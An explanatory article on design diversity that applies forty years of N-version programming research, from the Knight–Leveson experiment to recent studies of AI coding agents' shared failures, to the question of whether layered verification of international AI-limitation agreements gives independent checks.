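# Design diversity and the independence of AI verification layers

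## What is design diversity, and why do AI verification plans depend on it?

Design diversity means doing the same job with components designed differently, so that one design mistake does not defeat them all. Engineers took up the idea in the 1970s for computer programs that had to keep working, and it has since influenced aircraft controls and nuclear plant protection systems. It now matters in arms control too, where several groups of researchers have proposed ways for states to check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit artificial intelligence. The more detailed proposals combine several kinds of check, in the hope that they will not share a flaw. Software engineers have argued for more than forty years about when differently designed components fail separately, and whether that hope is reasonable depends on the answer.

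### From spare copies to different versions

The simplest way to protect against failure is to have a spare. For example, three identical computers can run the same task while a voting circuit compares their outputs and passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. This works well against wear because identical machines tend to wear out at different times. A solder joint might crack in one machine this year and in another six years later.

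Software does not wear out, but if a programmer makes a mistake (a fault), every copy of the program contains it. An input that triggers the fault produces the same wrong result in every copy, so the vote is unanimous and wrong. A mistake in a chip's layout is also repeated in every copy, so a data center with 100,000 chips of one model holds 100,000 copies of the mistake. Testing removes many faults but cannot guarantee that none remain. Ammann and Knight, in *Data Diversity*, name two main techniques for building software that tolerates its own faults, and both rely on design diversity. One is the recovery block, which tests a program's result and switches to a differently designed program if the result fails. The other is N-version programming.

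Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. One group writes a specification that covers what the program must do, its data formats, when and how to compare results, and what to do if they disagree. Several teams then each write a program from it, called a version, without communicating with each other. The system runs all the versions on every input and compares or votes on their outputs. The other versions outvote a faulty one as long as most of them do not make the same error on the same input. That condition rests on Chen and Avizienis's conjecture that the "independence of programming efforts will greatly reduce the probability of identical software ..." in two or more versions.

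### Why states would have to check each other

A state that limits its own AI development while a rival carries on loses ground. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore treats restraint as rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, quote US Vice President JD Vance on the same worry. Asked in an interview about pausing dangerous AI development, Vance said he did not know whether it would be wise, because China might not pause too.

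Diplomacy has progressed somewhat since then. Talks on AI safety were among the main results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, although Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that could unsettle the talks. In November 2026 the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

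A broader agreement would need numerical limits on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organization that wants to halt the race toward superintelligence. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Verification would rely on tracking hardware, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and chips are easier to count than algorithms.

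What exactly would an inspector look for? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, call the party under inspection the prover and the party that inspects it the verifier. The prover confidentially declares what chips it owns and what it does with them. It can then cheat in four ways:

- it can lie about a declared use, for instance by naming the wrong training data;
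- it can declare a use truthfully and hope that nobody notices that it breaks a rule;
- it can run something undeclared in a data center that the verifier knows about;
- it can run something undeclared in a data center that the verifier does not know about.

A careful cheat will choose whichever of these is least likely to be detected, so the regime is roughly as good as its weakest part. That part may be the detection of hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones.

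### The six-layer proposal

Baker and colleagues group the available mechanisms into six verification layers, each meant to be able to reveal a violation on its own.

| Layer | How it would reveal a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Features built into the AI chips record what the chips do and sign the record | The verifier may not trust the chips' suppliers, and hardware flaws are hard to fix after manufacture |
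| Network taps | Devices on the cables capture data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, while separate chips re-run samples of the declared work | Measurements are imprecise, and a small violation fits inside the error |
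| Whistleblower programs | Staff have a protected way to report violations, and reasons to use it | A violator may need only a few loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state's agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | The work is adversarial, and third parties can hardly check the findings |

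The last three layers rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. Those numbers could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, which would weaken these layers.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent" and hold that a full implementation of any one of them could verify compliance on its own, so several together would provide redundancy. Theirs is one of four proposals, among the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, that have both on-chip and off-chip checks.

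The plan uses design diversity both across layers and within them. A chip's own log, the traffic on a cable and the current drawn from the wall are very different kinds of evidence about the same computation. Engineers call this functional diversity, which means checking the same thing through different physical quantities or different rules. Within a layer, Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could run the same computation on devices from different suppliers, so that a hidden backdoor in one supplier's devices would make the results disagree. This resembles N-version programming, but with different hardware instead of different programs. They also suggest running backup safety evaluations on separate chips with different test data.

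Baker and colleagues say that many of these technologies still need to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research has made substantial progress. The personnel layers are closer to ready, though their effectiveness is unknown. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says some of them could be tried out in enforcing existing chip export controls.

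The claim that the verification layers are independent rests on analysis. Baker and colleagues drew on the literature, 18 expert interviews and their own attempts to find ways around each mechanism and counter those workarounds. Nobody could have measured how often two layers would miss the same violation, because most of the devices had not been built. The layers also share some parts, such as the trusted computers that would analyze readings from both taps and sensors.

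### Attestation, trusted execution and zero-knowledge proofs

Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the signing key sits inside the hardware, and the signature ties a measurement of the running software to that particular device, so someone elsewhere can check both without trusting the software. The key is the weak point because, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification, current chips cannot stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it.

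A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that shields data and code from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that these areas are standard in modern processors and increasingly common in AI chips, including the H100. Rival states could use one to run one side's secret tests on the other side's secret model, with only the result leaving the protected area.

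A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state could use one to show that a particular output came from a particular model while keeping the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) secret. The proof's value depends on soundness, meaning that a false claim has only a negligible probability of passing as proved. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the computation it verifies.

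### An example: State A and State B

In a hypothetical example, two states have signed an agreement with the thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft. State A is the prover. For each of its large training runs, it declares the chips, code, data, duration and finished model. State B is the verifier and, to keep the example simple, already knows where all of State A's chips are. It checks the declarations with three layers.

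The attested chip logs come first. State A's chips start up only with approved system software, which keeps a signed record of every job. State B compares these records with the declarations to look for undeclared jobs.

In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, which has been specified but not yet built, network taps sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world. They compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. State B receives only the hashes, but it can later pick some and require State A to send the matching data to a secure facility, where rerunning the computation shows whether the declared work produced that traffic. Baker and colleagues would also like taps between the chips, where an undeclared training run would have to exchange data.

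The power meters can show that State A's chips used more electricity than the declared runs should need, a possible sign of undeclared computing, but they cannot show that the declared runs took place as described. To test that, State B also re-runs randomly chosen segments of the declared training on chips it trusts and checks whether it gets approximately the same results.

Suppose State A trains an extra model on the declared chips at night. The run should appear as an unexplained job in the logs, as traffic with no declared source, and as extra power use. To hide it, State A would have to falsify the logs, disguise the traffic, and keep the extra power use within the meters' margin of error.

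### Two meanings of "independent"

The layers in this example could be independent in either of two senses. They are separately developed if different teams, who do not communicate, build the logging software, the taps and the meters. An auditor could confirm this from contracts and personnel records. Two layers are statistically independent if learning that one missed a violation does not change the probability that the other missed it too.

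Only statistical independence permits multiplication. Suppose that each of State B's three layers misses 10% of violations. If their misses are statistically independent, the share that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. Out of a thousand violations, one would go unnoticed. This is a remarkable return on three mediocre instruments, and it is the reason that a stack of imperfect layers looks so attractive.

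If the layers are not independent, the second and third factors must be conditional probabilities. The second is the probability that the taps miss a violation given that the logs missed it, and the third is the probability that the meters miss it given that both the logs and the taps did. Suppose each is 50%, perhaps because a state that can falsify the logs can usually disguise its traffic too. The probability that all three layers miss a violation is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 times as high as it would be with independent layers. If all three layers miss exactly the same violations, the probability is 10%, the same as with one layer. Each layer on its own misses 10% of violations in all of these cases, so State B could not determine which case it was in by testing the layers one at a time.

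Dependence between layers can also help. Baker and colleagues note that defeating the on-chip layer may require people to find flaws, tamper with chips or alter a design at the factory, and each of them is a potential whistleblower. A violation that the chips miss might then be more likely than average to reach State B through a whistleblower program, and the two layers together would catch more violations than the multiplication predicts.

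Multiplying probabilities is safe in one part of the example. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 randomly chosen challenges will hit at least one false record with a probability of 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. State B can rely on this calculation because it picks the records itself, at random. But verification layers are designed by people, often with similar training and from the same specification, and developing them separately is at best a reason to expect that their mistakes will differ. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that separate development would make identical faults much rarer, which is a weaker claim than statistical independence. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in the 1980s, their results contradicted it.

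## Do programs written by separate teams fail independently?

Early experiments with N-version programming found shared mistakes, but none was designed to test whether the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson reported the first such test in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and every program ran on the same million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

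### The missile-interceptor experiment

The task came from an aerospace company. A program receives up to 100 points that represent radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. One condition is that a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. An earlier experiment had used the same task, and its organizers had found unexpected ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove them, since an unclear specification can lead separate teams to make the same mistake.

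The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other, though they could consult any textbook. They emailed their questions, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Each finished Pascal program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program. A common test would have removed the same faults from every program, reducing the dependence that Knight and Leveson wanted to measure.

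The reference was a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests. For each input, a program computes 241 true-or-false values: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15, and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from the reference program's. They would have missed a fault common to all 28 programs, but such a fault would also mean that the versions were even less independent than the results suggest.

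The programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Knight and Leveson treated each input as one unusual event on the radar. If such events came every ten minutes, the million test inputs would cover about twenty years.

### Counting the coincidences

Even independent programs will sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so a count of coincident failures means little without an expected count to set beside it. Knight and Leveson derived one from the failure rates of the individual versions. Let p1 be the probability that version 1 fails on a random input, p2 the same for version 2, and so on. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails is

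P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27).

The probability that exactly one fails is a sum with one term for each version. Each term takes P0 and replaces that version's probability of success with its probability of failure:

P1 = P0·p1/(1 − p1) + P0·p2/(1 − p2) + … + P0·p27/(1 − p27).

Whatever remains is the probability that two or more versions fail:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

With the measured failure rates, P0 is 0.981165 and P1 is 0.018708, which leaves 0.000127 for Pmore. If the versions failed independently, about 127 of the million inputs should have caused two or more versions to fail, but 1,255 did.

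| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1,255 | 127 |

The discrepancy is worst in the lower rows. If versions with these failure rates were independent, three would hardly ever fail on the same input, yet at least three failed on 704 inputs, and eight failed on two inputs. This weakens the case for adding versions to make up for dependence. A majority vote among five goes wrong only when at least three fail together, and the independence assumption underestimated triple failures the most.

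Could the excess have been chance? With K for the number of inputs that defeated two or more versions and n for the number of inputs, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − n·Pmore) / √(n·Pmore·(1 − Pmore)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, here about 11. The result was z = 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence. Because z grows with the number of inputs, the ratio of 1,255 to 127 is a better guide to how strong the dependence was.

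### Failures shared across two campuses

To check whether students made the same mistakes because they had attended the same lectures, Knight and Leveson counted the failures that each Virginia program shared with each Irvine program. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so if the two programs failed independently, they would probably share no failures, or perhaps one. Version 25, also from Irvine, failed on 97 inputs, and version 8 also failed on 94 of those.

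Other pairs shared few failures. Version 9, from Virginia, failed 53 times and shared only two of those failures with any Irvine program. The dependence was concentrated in certain pairs, and knowing where and by whom the programs were written would not have identified those pairs in advance. For example, personnel records would have shown that versions 8 and 20 were developed separately.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

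Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more versions, according to their preliminary analysis. Many of the faults that did not produce correlated failures were slips, such as using the wrong array index. The faults that did were more obscure, and two of them show how people working separately made the same error.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Two angles between 0 and 180 degrees are equal exactly when their cosines are, but a computer stores a limited number of digits, and the cosine barely changes near 0 and 180 degrees. The cosines of 0 and 0.1 degrees differ by less than two millionths, so a comparison that ignores small differences can treat the two angles as equal. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the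 same input only eight times.

The other example concerns three points on a straight line. A program can test for this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their algorithms differed, but the first version failed every time the second did.

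Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. A voter compares only outputs, and two programs can contain the same fault but seldom fail together, as with the cosines. Apparently different logical errors can also make programs fail on the same inputs, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* when they traced the failures back to the code. They explain that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution at once, which fits the theory that demands vary in difficulty. They also concluded that minor changes to the way the programs were developed would not have helped much.

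Given this finding, a reviewer who compares two programs and finds no mistake in common still cannot conclude that they would fail on different inputs.

### The dispute with Avizienis

Avizienis, the co-inventor of N-version programming, did not accept the result as a fair test of the method, and neither did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. The argument went on for years and became so bad-tempered that Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their critics' objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

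The critics wrote of "classroom programmers" and a casual process. Knight and Leveson replied that Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had also used students, though they were paid and worked over a summer. They also pointed to an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program's failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with no such experience. One case doesn't show how a group of professionals would have done. Knight and Leveson thought students' errors might be more random than professionals', in which case professional versions might fail together more often, but they had no data on this.

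Critics also complained that 200 acceptance tests are far too few for software on which lives depend, but the reply to this complaint is stronger. The students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests only checked whether a program was fit to enter the experiment. Few programs failed this check. The finished versions also had much lower failure rates than the versions in those UCLA experiments that published failure rates. More testing might not have removed the dependence either. In a separate study, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures, perhaps because the people who write tests overlook the same cases as the people who write programs.

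Avizienis and Lyu also argued that a properly controlled process gives different results. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages, and only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that this counted faults, whereas independence is a property of failures, and they found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also questioned how diverse the six programs were, because the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and data structures, while their own took six pages and left such choices open.

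Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that a system fails only when similar wrong outputs win the vote. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed, and that voting separately on each of the 241 values left their results unchanged. This distinction doesn't matter for a verification layer whose only output is "violation" or "no violation", because two layers that miss the same violation have given the same wrong answer.

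The critics were partly right about process. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compared the main experiments and found fewer faults, and fewer shared faults, where development rules were stricter. The Knight–Leveson programs had about 3 faults per thousand lines of code. Programs in a later flight-control experiment, which had a clearer specification and much heavier acceptance testing, had about 0.05, and 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. But the gain came largely from better programs, and Bishop did not find that the remaining failures were independent. Bishop concluded that diversity inspires most confidence when the programs are already unlikely to contain design faults.

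Bishop also identified a reason that the interceptor task might exaggerate dependence. Its specification has many conditions that are true if any one of several things is true. A program can be wrong about one of these things without consequence as long as another makes the condition true. The mistake becomes visible only when all the others are false, and because every version receives the same input, that happens in all of them at once. Unrelated mistakes can therefore cause failures on the same input. Bishop estimated that this effect could make coincident failures in the interceptor task ten or a hundred times as frequent as they would be under independence, which is enough to account for the whole excess that Knight and Leveson observed. Their rejection of independence still stands, but the amount of dependence they found might not carry over to a different kind of program.

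### The NASA experiment

A second large experiment, begun in 1985 under NASA's Langley Research Center, used a different kind of program. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the main analysis in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 versions of a navigation program that calculates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors and identifies which of them have failed. Most of this is arithmetic, so there is little room for the masking effect that Bishop described.

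The process was also stricter. Teams of two wrote the programs, which had to pass 75 acceptance tests. Twenty new programmers then ran about 1,200 more tests to certify the programs and corrected the faults they found. The programs then ran on more than 900,000 simulated flight inputs. Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that seven of the 20 versions never failed on those inputs, but up to eight failed at once on some of them. Knight and Leveson report that the NASA group, like them, concluded that the failures were not independent. That group included Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

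The specification was less clean than the one for the interceptor, and Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, traced several of the early shared faults to it. Fifteen of the 20 programs had the same problem with failed sensors because the specification was unclear. Other faults are harder to attribute to the specification. Eleven programs did not trim the sensor readings to 12 bits as instructed, and seven crashed if every sensor had failed, most of them because they tried to divide by zero. Before certification, six versions reported the same wrong acceleration on some inputs, even though an acceleration consisted of three decimal numbers, which were unlikely to match by chance. Certification removed many of these faults. Those that surfaced in the flight simulations were all design or coding mistakes, and some still affected as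 many as five versions.

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, tested pairs of versions for independence and then looked for the mistakes behind the results. They list 14 pairs whose correlated failures came from related misconceptions, and 17 pairs that failed together because of unrelated ones. This agrees with what Brilliant and colleagues found in the interceptor programs. In one case, two versions contained the same mistake, but it never made them fail together because the faulty code ran in different situations.

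Walker and Caglayan also examined whether spreading the work over several universities helped. Teams at one of the four sites did share fewer misconceptions with the rest, but the study concluded that using different sites was not enough to reduce related errors significantly, and so was unlikely to reduce coincident failures. This result does not refute a proposal to have verification devices built in different countries, where training and tools would differ much more than they did between American campuses in 1985, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who expects distance alone to produce independence.

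### What voting still gained

Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent for the interceptor problem in their experiment, so a reliability estimate that assumes independence may be too optimistic. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they wrote that it did not mean N-version programming does not work. Using more versions might still deliver the reliability a system needs, if its designers calculate the number of versions with a model that allows for coincident failures. In the meantime, they advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake.

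Majority voting among three versions cut the average failure rate about nineteenfold, from 702 failures per million inputs for a single version to 37. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 1 per million. Multiplying the failure rates would therefore have correctly predicted that three versions are much better than one, but would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than thirty.

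An error of that size matters most when the target failure rate is extremely low. US aviation rules, as engineers apply them, allow critical systems no more than one failure per billion hours of operation. Knight and Leveson wrote that nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee this reliability.

Estimates of the gain in the NASA experiment vary widely. Knight and Leveson's failure rates, 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, amount to about a thirtyfold improvement. Bishop puts the average at only fourfold, and Cai and colleagues at between 80- and 330-fold. The estimates use different methods, and the data are lopsided because a single wrongly initialized variable in one version caused more than half of the nearly 100,000 failures. The gain also varied greatly between combinations of versions. Bishop reports that most groups of three outvoted every failure, but for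 one group in ten the failure rate fell by 20% or less.

The best evidence for the critics came later. In 2002 Lyu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had 34 student teams write the NASA navigation program again, from a specification that by then was free of most of its errors. Cai and colleagues report that only four versions failed in 100,000 random tests. Two versions failed together 57 times, and three or more never did. Multiplying the four versions' failure rates gives about 63 coincident failures, so the total was close to what independence predicts. Individual pairs differed more from the prediction. One pair failed together 25 times, where independence predicts eight, and another never failed together, where it predicts 17. Four faulty programs, one of which Cai and colleagues describe as poorly written, are also a small basis for any general claim.

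Reliance on student programmers has always limited the size of such experiments. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N version programming* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the interceptor experiment in June 2026 with programs that AI models wrote from the original specification.

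## Do programs written by different AI coding agents fail independently?

AI now writes a large share of new code. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least once a week. A coding agent is a program that lets an AI model write files, run the code and correct its own errors. The same survey found that AI generates 47% of new code (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). At Google, the share was 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall, though engineers still have to approve the code (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*).

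A few tools do most AI coding. Plushcap's *AI Coding Agents*, a summary of the JetBrains survey, reports that 31% of developers use Claude Code as their main AI coding tool. Amplifying (2026) attributes 91% of publicly visible agent output to three agents, although that figure partly depends on which agents label their output.

Suppose State B orders the software that checks State A's chip logs from a company in one country and the software that checks the network taps from a company in another. Even if the two teams never spoke, both might have used the same model to write most of their code, and the mistakes that model tends to make could then appear in both products.

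### The interceptor experiment with agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) followed Knight and Leveson's design as closely as they could. They used five agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. Each model wrote the interceptor program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 combinations of model and language. The agents received the same materials as Knight and Leveson's students, plus a short prompt that did not suggest an algorithm.

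Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed, and four gave wrong answers. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and counted failures the same way Knight and Leveson had. Twenty-seven programs never failed, including all 11 from Codex. The average was 387 failures per million inputs, compared with 702 for the students' programs in 1986. The Shape of Code cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the students.

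The programs did not fail independently. Ron and colleagues calculated the expected number of coincident failures with Knight and Leveson's formula:

| Programs | Number | Inputs expected to defeat two or more | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 3 | 419 |

One program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance alone would make it fail together with another program about 85 times, which accounts for most of the 115. This program makes the agents look less alike in the top row than the students, whose programs failed together about ten times as often as expected. The Rust and Pascal programs, which did not include this one, failed together about 85 and 155 times as often as expected, respectively.

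The number 419 appears three times because programs in all three languages failed on largely the same inputs. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those 121 pairs, 87 were of programs from different agents and 81 were of programs in different languages. The published totals add up exactly if 18 programs shared the same 419 failures, 16 of those 18 had no other failures, and two other programs shared a separate set of ten failures.

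### The wrong circle

Most of the failures involved two of the 15 launch conditions, both of which depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, called the minimum enclosing circle. Many of the programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

The two circles are the same for a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but they can differ greatly for a flatter one. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), while the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the condition specifies a radius of 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly reject them.

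The acceptance test usually missed this fault, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of failing at least once in 200 random tests. The Rust programs failed on no other conditions. Changing the language did not prevent the mistake, since the formula is equally wrong in Pascal, Python and Rust.

Like the students' errors with angles, this was a gap in geometry, though Ron and colleagues also trace a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification. They list shared training data as one possible reason for the agents' similarity, but their experiment could not separate its effect from that of the problem's difficulty, which had also led people to make mistakes forty years earlier.

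### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues also simulated majority voting with all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They conclude that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy.

Voting cut the average number of failures by a factor of about three, compared with nineteen for the students' programs. Much of the threefold reduction came from outvoting the single worst program. Without that program, the average is 173 failures for a single version and about 123 for a group of three, a reduction of less than a third.

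Assuming independence would have badly underestimated how often the vote is wrong here. The 115 expected coincidences are spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs, so its vote should be wrong on about 0.3 inputs in a million. The actual figure was 131, more than 400 times as high, which is a far larger error than with the students' programs. In nearly a third of the groups, two of the three programs contained the circle mistake, which made the vote wrong on all 419 inputs.

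### Twelve models on 224 problems

When a study uses a single specification, one common mistake can determine its result. A month later, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) published a much broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests.

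For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, they should share about 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures. On average across the problems, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, this rose to 72%, and the average correlation score rose from 2.04 to 3.39, where 0 means independence. Part of the rise may come from the method, because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and the score grows with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same.

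Nogueira and colleagues then measured what these shared failures cost a voting system. They call their measure redundancy effectiveness, the fraction of the improvement expected under independence that voting actually delivers:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_vote is the reliability of the group when it votes, and R_independent is the reliability the voting group would have if its programs failed independently. Reliability is the share of problems on which a program or group passes every test. If single programs solve 80% of the problems on average, the group would solve 90% if its programs failed independently, and it actually solves 84%, the effectiveness is 4/10, or 0.4. A value of 1 would mean that voting works as well as it would with programs that fail independently.

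| Group | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt type | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt types | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made the most difference, changing the language made some, and changing the prompt made hardly any. Going from three versions to five barely helped, and effectiveness fell slightly for programs from the same model. In absolute terms, voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five.

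The choice of models also matters. The best pairing, GPT-OSS from OpenAI and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, had an effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. Some pairings of weaker models did far worse, and one had a negative effectiveness in groups of five, meaning that voting made the group less reliable than its members. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the most reliable pairing. A buyer might therefore do better to use the best model alone, but identifying it requires tests that resemble the real task.

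Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, programs had to decide whether certain values were connected, based on their arrangement on a grid. Most of the 34 programs that failed had the same underlying fault, even though they failed in 16 different patterns. They relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored the layout. A different set of tests could have made many of these programs fail together.

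### Comparing the results

Both studies found that AI-written programs share failures, but they suggest different answers about how much a second vendor helps. Programs from different agents often had identical failures in the interceptor experiment, while changing the model gave the largest gain on the contest problems. Averaging may explain the difference, because the interceptor result depends heavily on one misconception that several vendors' models shared, while the contest result covers problems both with and without such a misconception. A buyer who commissions a single piece of software has only one task, as in the interceptor experiment, and cannot know in advance whether it will prompt a shared misconception.

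Ron and colleagues tested only one specification and generated one program per combination, so a rerun would give different counts. Nogueira and colleagues used short problems and mostly small or mid-range models, and they excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for those models. They argue that contest problems favor independence because the specifications are clear, so larger software would probably show no more independence. That is plausible for errors caused by misunderstanding the specification, but a short problem offers few places to go wrong, which could lead programs to make the same mistakes.

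*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that 14 models wrote for three small mathematical tasks with thousands of contest entries that people wrote before AI coding tools became common. A pair of programs fails only if both programs fail, much as a violation escapes two verification layers only if both miss it. The AI programs again failed together more often than independence predicts, though less so than the human programs on two of the tasks.

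Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one usually reduced failures the most. One task was to decide whether a factorial is divisible by a given number. At an average failure rate of one in 100,000, adding a second program that failed independently would reduce failures 100,000-fold. Two human-written programs reduced them 212-fold, two AI-written programs 119-fold, and a mixed pair 407-fold. On another task, at a failure rate of one in 10,000, the mixed pair reduced failures 6,342-fold, compared with 10,000-fold if failures were independent. Almeida and colleagues caution that a single remaining fault can distort the results at such low failure rates. They also found a larger benefit from mixing programming languages, especially C++ with Java, than Nogueira and colleagues did.

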